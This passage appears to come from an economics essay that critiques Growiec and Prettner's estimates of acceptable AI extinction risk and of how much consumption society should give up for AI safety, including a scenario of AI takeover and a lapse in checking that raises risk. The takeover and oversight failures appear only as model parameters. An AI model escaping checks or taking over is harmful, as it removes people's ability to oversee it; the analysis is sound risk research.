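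The 0.28% figure has another weakness. The published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times what they need to survive. That number looks like dollars per person mistakenly used as a multiple of subsistence. People that rich would already be so close to the ceiling that growth could add almost nothing. At a more plausible 100 times subsistence, the acceptable risk is 6.2%. The AI researchers' median of 5% is far above the published limit but slightly below the corrected one.

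### What should society pay to reduce the risk?

Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption people should give up to remove the risk altogether. Here they set θ at 1, which makes the planner more willing to gamble and lowers the estimates. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, avoiding a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. Even if p₃ and p₄ are only 1% each, and the second failure comes 50 years after the takeover, removing both risks is worth about 25%. Assuming that consumption has unlimited benefits can therefore overturn the case against building transformative AI, but spending heavily to make it safer is still justified.

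The 87.5% is less implausible than it sounds because it is a share of consumption in an economy that grows by 30% a year. Giving it up would put people permanently about seven years behind. The first years would be very hard, since people would start with an eighth of their usual consumption, but after seven years they would be back to the level they had before. The figure is therefore not a guide to what a government should spend this year in an economy growing by 2%.

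Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". Their results support this only if more spending would reduce the risk, because they calculate what safety is worth but not how much safety a given sum buys. The value of checking likewise depends on how much it reduces the risk. In the example with V, the lapse in checking raised the risk from 2.0% to 3.6%. If the irreversible harm is extinction, avoiding that increase is worth about 28% of consumption by their formula, equivalent to being permanently about 13 months behind. If checks barely work, preventing the same lapse is worth a delay of less than three months.
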